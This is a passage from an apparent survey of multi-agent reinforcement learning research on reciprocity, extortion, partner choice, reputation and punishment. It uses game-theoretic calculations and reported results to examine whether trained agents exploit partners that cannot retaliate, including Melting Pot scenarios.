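When b = 2, c = 1, the agent starts with no reciprocity (r = 0) and the partner cooperates half the time, the update for p is 4η − 1/2 and the update for q is −4η − 1/2. If η is above 1/8, p rises and q falls, so the agent becomes more likely to return cooperation and less likely to forgive defection. Without the terms in η, both probabilities fall, and the agent ends up always defecting, as naive learners do.

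The two updates also show that, under LOLA, an agent gains from cooperating more only if its cooperation depends on what the partner does. If the agent raised p and q by the same amount, it would cooperate more whatever the partner did, and the terms in η would cancel, leaving only the cost c.

When Foerster and colleagues gave pairs of LOLA agents exact gradients in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 percent and earned an average of −1.06 per round, compared with −1 for permanent cooperation. With gradients estimated from sampled games, the figures were 66 percent and −1.17. In Coins, about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. The share dropped to about 60 percent when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour.

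Foerster and colleagues paired LOLA with other learning agents, and their main results include no partner that always cooperates. The formula suggests that the agent would learn to exploit such a partner if it knew that the partner would never learn. In that case η would be zero and, with x = 1, p would keep falling while q stayed the same.

LOLA has a weakness that affects how far these results extend. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed that two neural networks with different weights but identical behaviour can behave very differently after a single LOLA update. Their method, proximal LOLA, looks for the policy that does best after the partner has responded, with a penalty for changing the agent's behaviour too much in one update. It assumes that the partner updates in the same way. The penalty depends on action probabilities rather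 than network weights, so two networks that behave alike also change alike in the ideal version, but the versions that Zhao and colleagues could run are approximations.

They trained pairs of agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to the one Foerster and colleagues used. The table gives the average probability that an agent cooperates after each outcome of the previous round. "Separate" means the policy has one parameter for each outcome, and "network" means a neural network computes the probabilities.

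| Learning rule and policy | Both cooperated | Only the partner cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, separate | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, separate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, network | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proximal LOLA, network | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

LOLA with separate parameters learned exact tit-for-tat, but with a network it often learned to defect. Proximal LOLA with a network learned a more forgiving strategy, still cooperating 45 percent of the time after its partner defected on it. Its reciprocity for a first offence was therefore 0.99 − 0.45 = 0.54, just above the c/b of 1/2 needed to deter defection. A partner that kept defecting would be punished much more harshly, because the agent almost never cooperated after both had defected.

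From the first two columns of the same figures, we can estimate how a trained agent would treat a partner that always cooperates. The agent would defect after 1 percent of rounds of mutual cooperation and return to cooperation after 85 percent of its defections, so it would cooperate in about 99 percent of rounds. This estimate is rough because the probabilities are averages over 20 runs. Still, an agent of this kind that had stopped learning would rarely exploit an unconditional cooperator, even though that partner would never retaliate. If the agent kept learning against that partner, it would have a strong incentive to start defecting.

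Zhao and colleagues consider unconditional cooperation undesirable, but they didn't run this test. They tested proximal LOLA agents against a fixed partner that always defected, and the agents mostly defected too.

They also tested both methods in Coins and found a bug in the original code, which gave the coin to the red player whenever both players reached it at once. They say this makes Foerster and colleagues' Coins results impossible to reproduce, so the 80 percent figure may be unreliable. In the corrected game, with a different network and shorter episodes, proximal LOLA agents came close to the highest possible cooperative reward. LOLA agents picked up fewer of their own coins and soon learned to always defect against the fixed defector.

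### Retaliating without knowing how the partner learns

A LOLA agent needs its partner's parameters, or at least a good model of the partner's policy, and it has to assume how the partner learns. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) removed these requirements in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* by adding a reward for reciprocating. Their agents, called Reciprocators, still need to see every player's actions and rewards.

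A Reciprocator first measures influence. One player's influence on another is the change that its action makes to the other's expected return, compared with what the first player usually does in that situation. The Reciprocator then keeps a balance B and receives an extra reward at each step:

B(t) = B(t−1) + (partner's influence on it) − (its influence on the partner)

extra reward = B(t−1) × (its influence on the partner)

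Suppose that in Coins neither player usually takes the other's coins, and ignore any later effects. The partner takes one of the Reciprocator's coins, an influence of −2, and the balance falls from 0 to −2. If the Reciprocator then takes one of the partner's coins, its influence is also −2, so it receives an extra reward of (−2) × (−2) = 4 on top of the usual 1 for the coin. This returns the balance to 0, so further revenge earns no extra reward. If the partner has been helpful, the balance is positive and the Reciprocator earns extra reward by helping in return.

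Independent learners in the orchard gained nothing from punishing a rival unless it also brought them apples. The extra reward solves this problem because the Reciprocator gains as soon as it punishes, without waiting for its partner to improve.

Zhou and colleagues estimate usual behaviour from several past episodes, because otherwise a partner could behave badly for one episode and have this count as normal in the next. They report that Reciprocators led purely selfish naive learners to mutually beneficial behaviour in sequential social dilemmas, and resisted exploitation by agents that try to shape their partner's learning.

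Influence is measured against an agent's usual behaviour, so a partner that always cooperates has zero influence, and its cooperation never adds to the balance. If the Reciprocator takes one of the partner's coins, the balance becomes positive, and taking another brings a negative extra reward. But if the Reciprocator keeps stealing until stealing is its usual behaviour, its influence on the partner is also zero. The extra reward then disappears, while the ordinary reward for the coins remains. This follows from the definitions, but whether a trained Reciprocator would get that far is an empirical question.

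Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, went back to the idea of switching between two policies, but their agent learns both from its own rewards. It has a model that predicts how the partner will reply to each of its actions. To estimate what an action is worth to the partner, the agent swaps the two players' roles in its own Q-function:

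Q(own action, partner's action) ± α Q(predicted reply, own action).

With a plus sign, the agent learns a cooperative policy that values both players' returns. With a minus sign, it learns a policy meant to lower the partner's return, which is a more hostile punishment than amTFT's selfish policy. The swap works if both players have the same actions and roughly the same kind of payoffs.

The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much less value the partner's actions have than a cooperative partner's would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes the partner for K steps and then cooperates again. The threshold and K are set by hand.

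Morri and colleagues tested their agent against a selfish learner that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, their agent always used its cooperative policy. In the other, it could switch between its two policies while still learning them. They used three repeated games, including the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both players receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.

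| Game | Always-cooperative agent's reward | PPO learner's reward against it | Joint reward, two PPO learners | Joint reward, PPO learner and switching agent | Highest possible joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player receives a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation, and a player who defects on a cooperator receives 4. The learner's 3.7 against the always-cooperative agent therefore corresponds to defecting in about 70 percent of rounds. With the switching agent, each player received almost exactly 3. The threat of retaliation lowered the learner's reward by about 0.7 per round and raised its partner's by about 2.3.

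The Stag Hunt result, which Morri and colleagues also count as exploitation, looks more like a failure to coordinate, because the learner earned 3.8 and would have earned 4 by cooperating.

Retaliation was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which players can also zap each other. The main difficulty in this game is sharing out the work, which punishment does little to solve. The joint reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for a PPO learner with the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO learner with the always-cooperative agent, but results varied so much across the five runs that this order could be due to chance. A zapped player can't clean the river, and the switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative agents trained together.

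### Extortion between agents that adapt

Morri and colleagues took CleanUp-Lite from Meulemans and colleagues (2025), who train "learning-aware" agents that take account of how others learn and try to influence that learning. Weis and colleagues use a related idea to explain why their sequence-model agents came to cooperate. They argue that an agent that adapts to its partner can be extorted, and that when two such agents extort each other, the mutual pressure leads them to cooperate.

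Extortion here means rewarding a partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile, while keeping most of the benefit. In the game with b = 2 and c = 1 again, suppose the extorting agent cooperates 60 percent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects, so p = 0.6 and q = 0. If the partner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, it earns an average of (2 × 0.6 − 1)x = 0.2x per round, and the agent earns (2 − 0.6)x = 1.4x. The partner's best response is to always cooperate, which earns it 0.2 per round and the agent 1.4. With full mutual cooperation, each would earn 1.

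Extortion works only on a partner that changes its behaviour in response to what it earns. A partner with a fixed policy can be exploited if it cooperates too readily, but no pressure will make it cooperate more.

There is a hint of this in Foerster and colleagues' results. When a LOLA agent trained with a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 per round and the naive learner earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners trained together, which earned −1.99 each, but the LOLA agent gained more. Two LOLA agents trained together earned −1.04 each.

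Suppose that both players in the example try to extort each other with p = 0.6 and q = 0. If neither adapts, cooperation dies out, because 40 percent of cooperative moves go unreturned and neither player restarts it. But each player faces a partner with a reciprocity of 0.6, which is above c/b = 0.5, so each can earn more by cooperating more often. If both do so, they approach full cooperation and a payoff of 1 each. Each must still cooperate less after a defection, however, because a player that cooperates whatever happens has a reciprocity of zero, which leaves its partner with no reason to cooperate.

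Weis and colleagues' agents adapted within a single game, without any change to their network weights. They learned to do this from the games where they had to work out which fixed player they were facing. This would explain why they defected when the researchers told them which player it was. An agent that already knows its partner has less need to adapt during the game, so the partner has less to gain from putting pressure on it.

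### Whose reward counts?

The selfish learners that these retaliators taught to hold back maximised their own reward throughout. Their restraint was an exact or approximate best response to what the retaliator would do if harmed. Some of the retaliators' objectives do include their partner's reward. In amTFT, the cooperative policy maximises the sum of both players' rewards. Morri and colleagues' agent adds an estimate of its partner's return when it cooperates and subtracts it when it punishes. A Reciprocator's extra reward can favour helping or harming its partner, depending on the balance.

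The same is true of LOLA agents, although V² appears in their update, because they use it only to predict which way the partner will learn. Subtracting 1,000 from the partner's reward in every outcome would leave every term in the update unchanged.

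## Can the loss of partners or reputation restrain agents as punishment does?

The retaliators described so far mostly faced partners that could not leave. In a larger population, an agent can harm one player and move on to the next, so the victim's own response matters less. Other players may still restrain the agent by avoiding it or by punishing it on the victim's behalf, but only if they know what it did and have some reason to act on it.

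### Choosing partners by their last move

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a population of 20 independent Q-learners. In every round, each agent picks another, which can't refuse, and they play one Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. When choosing a partner, an agent sees the last move every other agent made against any opponent.

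When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents quickly learned to always defect. When agents could choose their partners, they also began by defecting. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become better at picking partners that had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them. After about 5,000 episodes, agents began to defect on partners whose last move was a defection, and exploitation fell steeply. From about 15,000 episodes on, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played tit-for-tat.

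A calculation suggests why choice led to exploitation first. Suppose agents pick only known cooperators, and each cooperator gets picked once per round on average. An agent that always defects earns 4 from the game it starts, and nobody picks it. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 from the game it starts, and another 3 from the game someone else starts with it if that player also cooperates. If a fraction f of players cooperate, cooperating earns 3 + 3f on average, which is more than 4 only when f is above 1/3. Early in training almost all agents defected, so an agent lost little when others stopped picking it.

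A defector that picks a tit-for-tat player earns 1 instead of 4. Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that cooperation would not have emerged without tit-for-tat. The threat of exclusion therefore worked alongside direct punishment in this experiment, so we can't tell how far that threat alone would have restrained agents.

The punishment often came from a third party, since the defector's last victim could have been any agent. Punishing made an agent less likely to be picked as a partner, because other agents saw only that it had defected. Unconditional cooperators avoided this, and for part of the training they earned more than the tit-for-tat players that restrained defectors. They also benefited from the short record, because a defector that sees one cooperative move can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat player.

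### Leaving a partner when nobody keeps a record

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removes the public record. Its 20 Q-learners also play a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in episodes of 20 rounds. Either player can leave after each round. If one does, both get random new partners from the other free players. New partners know nothing about each other. Each agent learns one rule for its first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

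Under random matching, the agents again learned to defect. When they could stay with a partner or leave, cooperation rose to about 75 percent after 5 million episodes. Most agents learned to defect in the first round with a new partner, stay, and then cooperate. Many also learned to leave a partner that defected in later rounds.

The defection against strangers helps to make losing a partner a disadvantage. If strangers cooperated straight away, an agent could exploit one, leave, exploit the next, and earn 5 in every round. If they start by defecting, an agent that exploits an established partner earns 5, and then 1 in its first round with a stranger. Two rounds of cooperation would also have earned 6, so one round of initial defection cancels the gain from exploitation but does not outweigh it.

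The rest of the deterrent probably comes from the pool of available partners. Cooperators who have found each other stay together, so an agent that loses its partner is likely to meet defectors, and it loses another 2 in every extra round with one. In a simulation that Russell and colleagues examined closely, the cooperators paired up with each other late in training, which left the defectors with only other defectors.

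The researchers also let agents learn a separate rule for the second round. Most then defected in both of the first two rounds, and cooperation reached only about 60 percent after 10 million episodes. Two rounds of defection are a stronger deterrent, since exploiting a partner then earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds, while cooperating would have earned 9. But every new pair has to go through both rounds, and Russell and colleagues think that frequent switching and the larger number of possible strategies made it harder to learn which behavior earns the most reward in the long run.

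This kind of restraint does not extend to strangers, whom most agents exploited if they could. Early in training, many agents also learned to leave after the first round if the new partner had cooperated. Such an agent gets its payoff of 5 without giving the victim a chance to respond, and its next partner cannot know what it did. The option to leave therefore helps exploiters escape retaliation, even though it also allows victims to withdraw their cooperation.

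### Guarded trades and outside thieves

In these games, an agent can cheat a partner once before the partner reacts. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes agents that learned to trade in a way that left little chance to cheat. Four agents gather fruit and greens by day and meet around a campfire at night, because being in the dark carries a heavy penalty. Eating one kind of food earns 0.1 per step, and eating both at once earns 1. The game has no trading rules or weapons. Agents can only put down half a unit of food or pick up food on their square.

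After about 55,000 training iterations, the agents began to trade in pairs. Partners stood a square apart, each dropped some food, and then they swapped places and picked up what the other had left. To test these trades, the researchers took control of one agent at a time and made it cheat, either by taking back its own food after its partner had dropped some or by going for the partner's food without offering any. The distance between the agents gave the partner a chance to recover its food, and in every pair it did so in time.

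The prospect of losing future trade should also have strongly deterred cheating. Garbus and Pollack estimate that an exchange earns each agent about 4.5, while an agent whose partner cheats loses 0.5. A successful cheat would then earn about 5, only 0.5 more than an honest exchange. If the victim never traded again, the grim-trigger formula gives a threshold of 0.5/5 = 0.1, so even a very impatient agent would do better to trade honestly. We can't infer from the agents' honesty how much this threat mattered, because guarded trading would have prevented most cheating anyway.

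An outsider that steals from a trading pair has no trade with that pair to lose. When the researchers steered agents to steal from the other pair, the agents took food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs wouldn't start trading with an outsider next to them, some stopped trading after a theft, and others ignored the thief. A pair that stops trading denies the thief more food, but it also gives up its own gains from trade.

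A different pattern emerged in one trial, where an orange agent and a blue agent shared a fruit patch and a pink agent had a patch of greens to itself. Before trading with the blue agent, the pink agent left some greens for the orange one, which went to collect them and let the other two trade. When the researchers took over the pink agent and withheld the greens, the orange agent got in the way of the trade and took food that the blue agent had dropped. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, a term from research on food sharing for when an owner gives up some food because it isn't worth defending. The orange agent held back in return for the greens, which it received because it could obstruct the trade.

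### Choosing partners by colour

Losing partners deters harm only if an agent loses them because of what it did. Agents may instead judge potential partners by something easier to see. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, studied this in a game where six players pair up to row across a river for apples. Paddling is fast if both rowers do it. Flailing is slow but safe, and it reduces a paddling partner's reward by 0.5. Every player is purple or teal and wears a small badge that identifies it for one episode.

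The researchers trained each learner with a community of 20 bots, half of them paddlers and half flailers, with ten of each colour. They varied how closely colour matched rowing style. In one community, all the purple bots paddled and all the teal bots flailed. They then tested the learners with unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

Learners from biased communities kept choosing partners by colour, and did so more when the bias in training had been stronger. Memory helped a little, since learners with memory relied on colour less in the last race of an episode than in the first, while learners without it relied on colour more in the last race. But even in episodes of eight races, long enough to try all five other players, no type of learner reliably ignored colour.

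This also reduced the learners' own rewards. In a simplified model by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, a cooperator earns 3 with another cooperator and nothing with a defector, and a player's first choice of partner cooperates half the time. Over eight races, a player that chooses by colour and never drops a partner earns 12 on average, out of a possible 24. A player that drops defectors earns 21, and one that also watches how everybody else rows earns 22.5. The trained learners behaved most like the player that earns 12.

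For the players they choose between, selection by colour removes the incentive to behave well. A cooperator of the wrong colour gains few partners by cooperating, and a defector of the right colour loses few by defecting. In Wolfe and Plotkin's terms, the reciprocity of such a chooser is close to zero. (The bots here had stopped learning, so the experiment did not test whether they would have changed their behaviour in response.)

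### What happens when nobody can tell who did what

If concern for reputation restrains agents, they should behave worse when nobody can identify them. Anonymity is a useful test because it removes a bad consequence for the agent without changing the harm to others. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, with both people and trained agents playing Cleanup in groups of five. Players harm others in this game by free-riding, which means picking apples while others clean the river.

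In the identifiable condition, every player had its own colour, and a display showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own cleaning score. The 120 human participants played seven episodes under each condition. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later account of the same experiment, give these averages:

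| Players | Steps spent cleaning, identifiable | Steps spent cleaning, anonymous | Group reward, identifiable | Group reward, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 396 | 337 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Agents | 422 | 299 | 604 | 339 |

When anonymous, people cleaned 15 percent less and earned 20 percent less, while agents cleaned 29 percent less and earned 44 percent less. The two rows are not directly comparable, because people and agents played with different settings. Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity destroys cooperation, which is too strong a claim for these figures.

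Reputation is a plausible explanation for the human players' behaviour. They rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale when they were identifiable, and 1.8 when they were anonymous. But players could also fine one another, and anonymity makes free-riders harder to recognise and fine. Identifiable groups also took turns at the river more, and groups that did so tended to earn more. Some of the fall under anonymity may therefore come from weaker punishment or poorer coordination.

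The agents' result is harder to interpret as a response to the loss of future cooperation, because the researchers built in the concern for reputation. Each agent receives an extra reward of

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is its own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. They set α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent that cleans less than average loses about 15 times as much as one that cleans more than average by the same amount. It loses this reward even if no other agent reacts to its bad record.

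McKee and colleagues modeled anonymity by adding heavy noise to the information about contributions, and they trained a separate population on this noisy information. The comparison therefore shows how well a built-in aversion to cleaning less than others works when the information is poor. Hiding the identities of agents trained in the identifiable condition would more closely test whether their behavior depends on being identifiable, but the researchers tested each population only in the condition it had trained in.

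Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity would not affect the reciprocators of Eccles and colleagues, because these agents respond to how nicely others behave, whoever they are.

### Punishment by third parties

A victim that cannot retaliate, or even leave, may still be safe if onlookers punish the attacker. In the agents' version of Cleanup, a fined player loses 50 points. If an agent would gain 10 points by free-riding, it does better to clean when the chance of a fine is above 20 percent. This threshold is the same whoever issues the fine, so it doesn't depend on the victim's strength.

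It is hard to give onlookers a reason to punish. A player loses 1 point for each fine it issues, and most of the benefit from better behaviour goes to others. A selfish learner therefore does best to leave punishment to others, and if every learner does that, nobody fines the free-riders.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) give agents a built-in motive to punish whatever their group punishes. Agents show disapproval by firing a zapping beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, all the agents learn what it saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses this shared record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of the behaviour in view, and it has an incentive to punish behaviour that the classifier labels as disapproved. In these environments, an agent's colour changes with its recent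 behaviour, so an onlooker can punish an offence it did not witness.

Vinitsky and colleagues report that in two games with a free-rider problem, groups of these agents learned norms that reduced free-riding and raised the average return. Unlike many of the reciprocal agents in the previous section, these agents don't need to know one another's rewards or policies.

The classifier learns what the group punishes, which may be unrelated to what causes harm. Suppose several agents happen to zap players of some harmless colour early in training. The classifiers learn this pattern, and the motive to punish with the group then makes such zapping more common. Vinitsky and colleagues describe this as a bandwagon effect. It helps agents settle on one way of cooperating, but it doesn't ensure that the norm they settle on is good.

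Researchers call norms that neither help nor harm anyone directly "silly rules". Köster and others studied such rules in 2022, using a classifier written by hand rather than learned by the agents. According to Vinitsky and colleagues, the 2022 study showed that such a classifier can help agents learn to enforce and obey rules. Agents in such a system can strictly enforce a rule even when it protects nobody.

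Third-party norms can therefore protect a player that cannot retaliate, as long as others punish on its behalf. Whether they do depends on which behaviour the group has come to disapprove of, not on how weak the player is or how much harm it suffers.

Agents can instead leave punishment to a central authority. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) takes this idea from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that self-interested people would submit to a sovereign with the power to punish because life without one is much worse. Long's agents are modified Q-learners that take account of how others learn. They can vote by majority to establish a Sovereign, which then alters their rewards to favour cooperation. Long reports that the agents cooperated under this system in a social dilemma he designed for the purpose.

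With a sovereign, individual onlookers no longer have to give up reward each time someone is punished. But a majority of selfish voters has no reason to protect a player that has no vote and is of no use to them. And if agents gain more by cooperating only because the sovereign adjusts the rewards, those that keep learning will have a reason to defect again once the sovereign stops adjusting them.

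## What do agents do to partners who never retaliate?

Melting Pot's test scenarios include many players that cannot retaliate and have nobody to do it for them. Some cooperate whatever others do to them, some never fire a weapon, and some never move at all. The same games also contain players that do retaliate, so the two kinds can be compared. It is fairly clear which treatment of each kind would earn an agent the most reward. How trained agents treated them in practice is much less clear, because researchers mostly published what the agents earned and not what their partners lost.

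### How Melting Pot works

Agapiou and colleagues divide each game into two parts. The substrate is the physical world, with its map, objects and rules, and the background population is a set of bots that play there. Together they make a scenario, in which the agents being tested, called the focal population, fill the remaining places. Researchers may train their agents in the substrate however they like, as long as the agents don't meet the bots before the test. The agents don't learn during the test, so a scenario measures how behaviour learned among familiar players carries over to strangers.

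In a visitor scenario, the bots outnumber the focal agents. For example, one focal agent might join seven bots that always cooperate. A resident scenario has a majority of focal agents and tests whether a few unfamiliar bots disrupt how those agents play together.

The researchers trained many of the bots by reinforcement learning with altered rewards. For example, they penalised the pacifists for using the beam. For more complicated behaviour, they trained a network to pursue whichever goal it was given, then wrote a short script to change the goal in response to events in the game. One bot made this way cleans the river in Cleanup only if other players are cleaning.

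Agapiou and colleagues trained baseline agents with three algorithms. ACB (actor-critic baseline) is a standard method that learns a policy together with an estimate of future reward. V-MPO is another general-purpose algorithm. OPRE, designed for games with several agents, chooses a broad option and then picks actions that fit it. Each agent trained for a billion steps with others of its own kind, and the researchers repeated the training three times in each substrate. All the agents had a memory, so unlike the agents in Gathering, they could in principle take account of a partner's earlier actions. The researchers also trained "prosocial" versions, which learned from the average reward of all the players instead of their own.

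The main score is the focal agents' average return, which excludes the bots' returns. The researchers rescale it so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, which makes scores comparable across games. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", an agent trained directly in the test scenario to maximise its own return.

### What would earn the most reward

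For most scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues say which policy would serve the focal agents best. In four of the games, their advice depends on how the partner responds:

| Game | Partner that never retaliates | Advice | Partner that retaliates | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Takes only its own coins | Take every coin | Takes every coin for a while after one theft, or after three | Take only your own coins |
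| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always cooperates | Always defect | Grim trigger or tit-for-tat | Cooperate |
| Chicken | Always plays dove | Play hawk | Plays hawk for good after meeting one hawk | Play dove |
| Cleanup | Always cleans | Never clean | Cleans only while at least two others do | At least two agents should clean some of the time |

Coins gives the closest comparison, because a theft earns the thief 1 and takes 2 from the owner, whoever the owner is. The harsher reciprocators respond to a single theft with 100 steps of punishment. Suppose 20 coins appear in that time, ten of each colour, and each player picks up half of each colour. The agent gains 10 from the coins it picks up and loses 10 from the partner's thefts, for a total of 0. If it had left the partner's coin alone, it would have earned 10 from its own coins, so it gave up 10 for a theft that earned it 1.

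With a partner that never retaliates, an agent could take all ten of its own coins and half of the partner's. It would then earn 15 instead of 10, and the partner would earn −5 instead of 10.

Two of the four reciprocators are more generous, responding only when the agent takes three coins within 150 steps. Agapiou and colleagues still advise taking none, but an agent can take two coins in every 150 steps without any response. With coins appearing at the same rate, this would raise the agent's return over that period from 15 to 17 and lower the partner's from 15 to 9. A best response would therefore take those two coins, just as it would use the unpunished first defection against the grim partners that ignore one.

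A fixed episode length can also make defection safe. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe an earlier version of the suite in which every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps. They note that the best policy against grim partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma is probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect, when those partners have no time left to retaliate. In version 2.0, the game has a 10 percent chance of ending at each 100-step mark after the first 1,000 steps, so an agent can't tell when defection is safe.

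Chicken is a weaker test of restraint than it looks, because even an agent that maximised the sum of both rewards would play hawk against a partner that always plays dove. Two doves earn 3 each, and two hawks earn nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 and the dove 2. Switching from dove to hawk against such a partner therefore raises the agent's reward by 2 and lowers the partner's by only 1.

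The punishment in Chicken is also milder. Once a grim partner has switched to hawk, the agent can still earn 2 per encounter by playing dove, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it can earn only 1. The threat deters the agent only if the discount factor between encounters is at least (5−3)/(5−2) = 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Some grim partners in Chicken forgive one or two hawks. A partner that switches when it meets its k-th hawk allows k − 1 free ones, and k ranges from 1 to 3. At one point Agapiou and colleagues advise playing hawk k times against each bot, but the k-th time would trigger the switch. (For bots with k = 2, they give the right number, which is one.)

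In another game, Gift Refinements, a token turns into three when a player gives it away. Some bots keep giving to players that never give anything back, so Agapiou and colleagues point out that an agent playing with them has no need to reciprocate.

An agent doesn't always gain by exploiting a partner that never retaliates, though. In the rowing game, an agent that flails beside a partner that always paddles lowers the partner's reward, but it also cuts the boat's average speed by about 70 percent, so the agent does better to paddle.

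### Mushrooms that feed everyone

None of the partners in Externality Mushrooms retaliates, but the best policy still depends on which ones the agent meets. A red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all the players, so with five players each gets 0.4. An agent that eats a red mushroom instead of a green one gains 0.6, while the other four together get 1.6 less. The eater also can't move for the five steps it takes to digest a green mushroom, which adds to the temptation to eat red ones.

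In one scenario, the agent joins four bots that prefer green mushrooms, and Agapiou and colleagues recommend eating red ones whenever there are any. In another, the four bots prefer red ones, and the researchers recommend eating some of each. Green mushrooms grow back only when a player eats a green or a blue one, so if everyone ate only red ones, the supply would eventually run out.

The agent has a reason to hold back only in the second scenario, where it would suffer from the shortage itself. In the first, the bots keep the supply going. A reward-maximising agent would therefore contribute more among selfish bots than among generous ones, the reverse of what a reciprocator would do.

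### Pacifists and players that do nothing

In the open version of Commons Harvest, the orchard game, five focal agents share the map with two bots that strip the trees. In one scenario the bots are quick to zap, and in the other they are pacifists. For both scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues recommend that the focal agents harvest sustainably and zap the bots when they come too close to a patch. They add that this should be easier with the pacifists, which can't fight back.

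Zapping these pacifists also keeps the trees alive for everyone else, so it is unclear how much of the zapping would count as exploitation. In the versions of the game with walled patches, the pacifists harvest unsustainably, while the bots that zap harvest sustainably if they get in. If agents treated the two differently there, we couldn't tell whether they were responding to the threat of being zapped or to the state of the trees.

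The most defenceless players are in Territory, where every bot is inert in some scenarios. Players paint walls in their own colour, and each painted wall gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step once the paint has dried. Two hits from the beam remove a player for the rest of the episode and free its walls for others to claim. Agapiou and colleagues write that, on the open map, it is rational for an agent facing eight inert bots to claim a very large share of the walls, and even all of them if it has already removed the other players.

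However, we can learn little about how agents treat harmless partners from a completely inert bot. It claims no walls, so removing it doesn't free any, and the agent could paint the whole map without firing at it. Removal also doesn't reduce the bot's reward, because it was never going to earn any.

Removing the bot is worthwhile only if it might start playing later. In an invented example, an agent holds 30 walls, which yield a reward of 0.3 per step, and there is a 10 percent chance that the bot will start playing and permanently take half of them. With γ = 0.99, losing 15 walls would reduce the agent's return by 0.15/(1 − 0.99) = 15, so the expected loss is 1.5. The agent's walls yield that much in five steps, so it would be worth delaying its painting for up to about five steps to remove the bot. An agent that fired at an inert bot might be protecting itself against a future rival, and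 the bot's return would be zero either way.

### What the trained agents did

In Coins, none of the baseline agents learned to cooperate. Agapiou and colleagues established this by watching them play, because the rescaled scores look good. They explain that the random agent had a large negative return, which made every other agent look skilful by comparison. (Against a partner that takes only its own coins, a player can't have a negative return. This explanation therefore can't apply to the scenario with the pure cooperator, unless the bot sometimes took the wrong coins.)

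These agents hadn't learned any restraint in Coins, so removing the threat of retaliation couldn't reduce it. We therefore can't use them to find out whether restraint depends on retaliation.

Leibo and colleagues published Prisoner's Dilemma returns for the 2021 version of the suite. In each scenario below, one visiting agent joined seven bots, and the figures are that agent's average return. A3C is an earlier version of ACB.

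| Agent | Bots that always cooperate | Bots that defect for good after two defections | Bots that defect for good after one defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 30.9 | 52.3 | 32.9 |
| OPRE | 28.2 | 46.8 | 30.5 |
| V-MPO | 21.3 | 33.3 | 24.1 |
| Prosocial versions of all three | 5.5 to 6.0 | 7.5 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 9.1 |
| Exploiter | 55.7 | 60.8 | 36.8 |
| Random | 1.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

With the unconditional cooperators, the selfish agents earned between three and six times as much as their prosocial versions. The gain from defecting can't explain most of this difference. With the payoffs of version 2.0, defecting on a full cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, which is less than twice as much. Agapiou and colleagues mention another likely reason in their account of the newer version. So many players collect green tokens that the tokens often run out, which makes it hard for a cooperator to get a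 high score, while a defector has little competition for red tokens.

Comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of retaliation either. The random agent acts the same way whichever bots it meets. If the bots had differed only in whether they retaliated, it would have earned at least as much from the ones that never did. It earned less than half as much from them, so the bots must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how often they had encounters.

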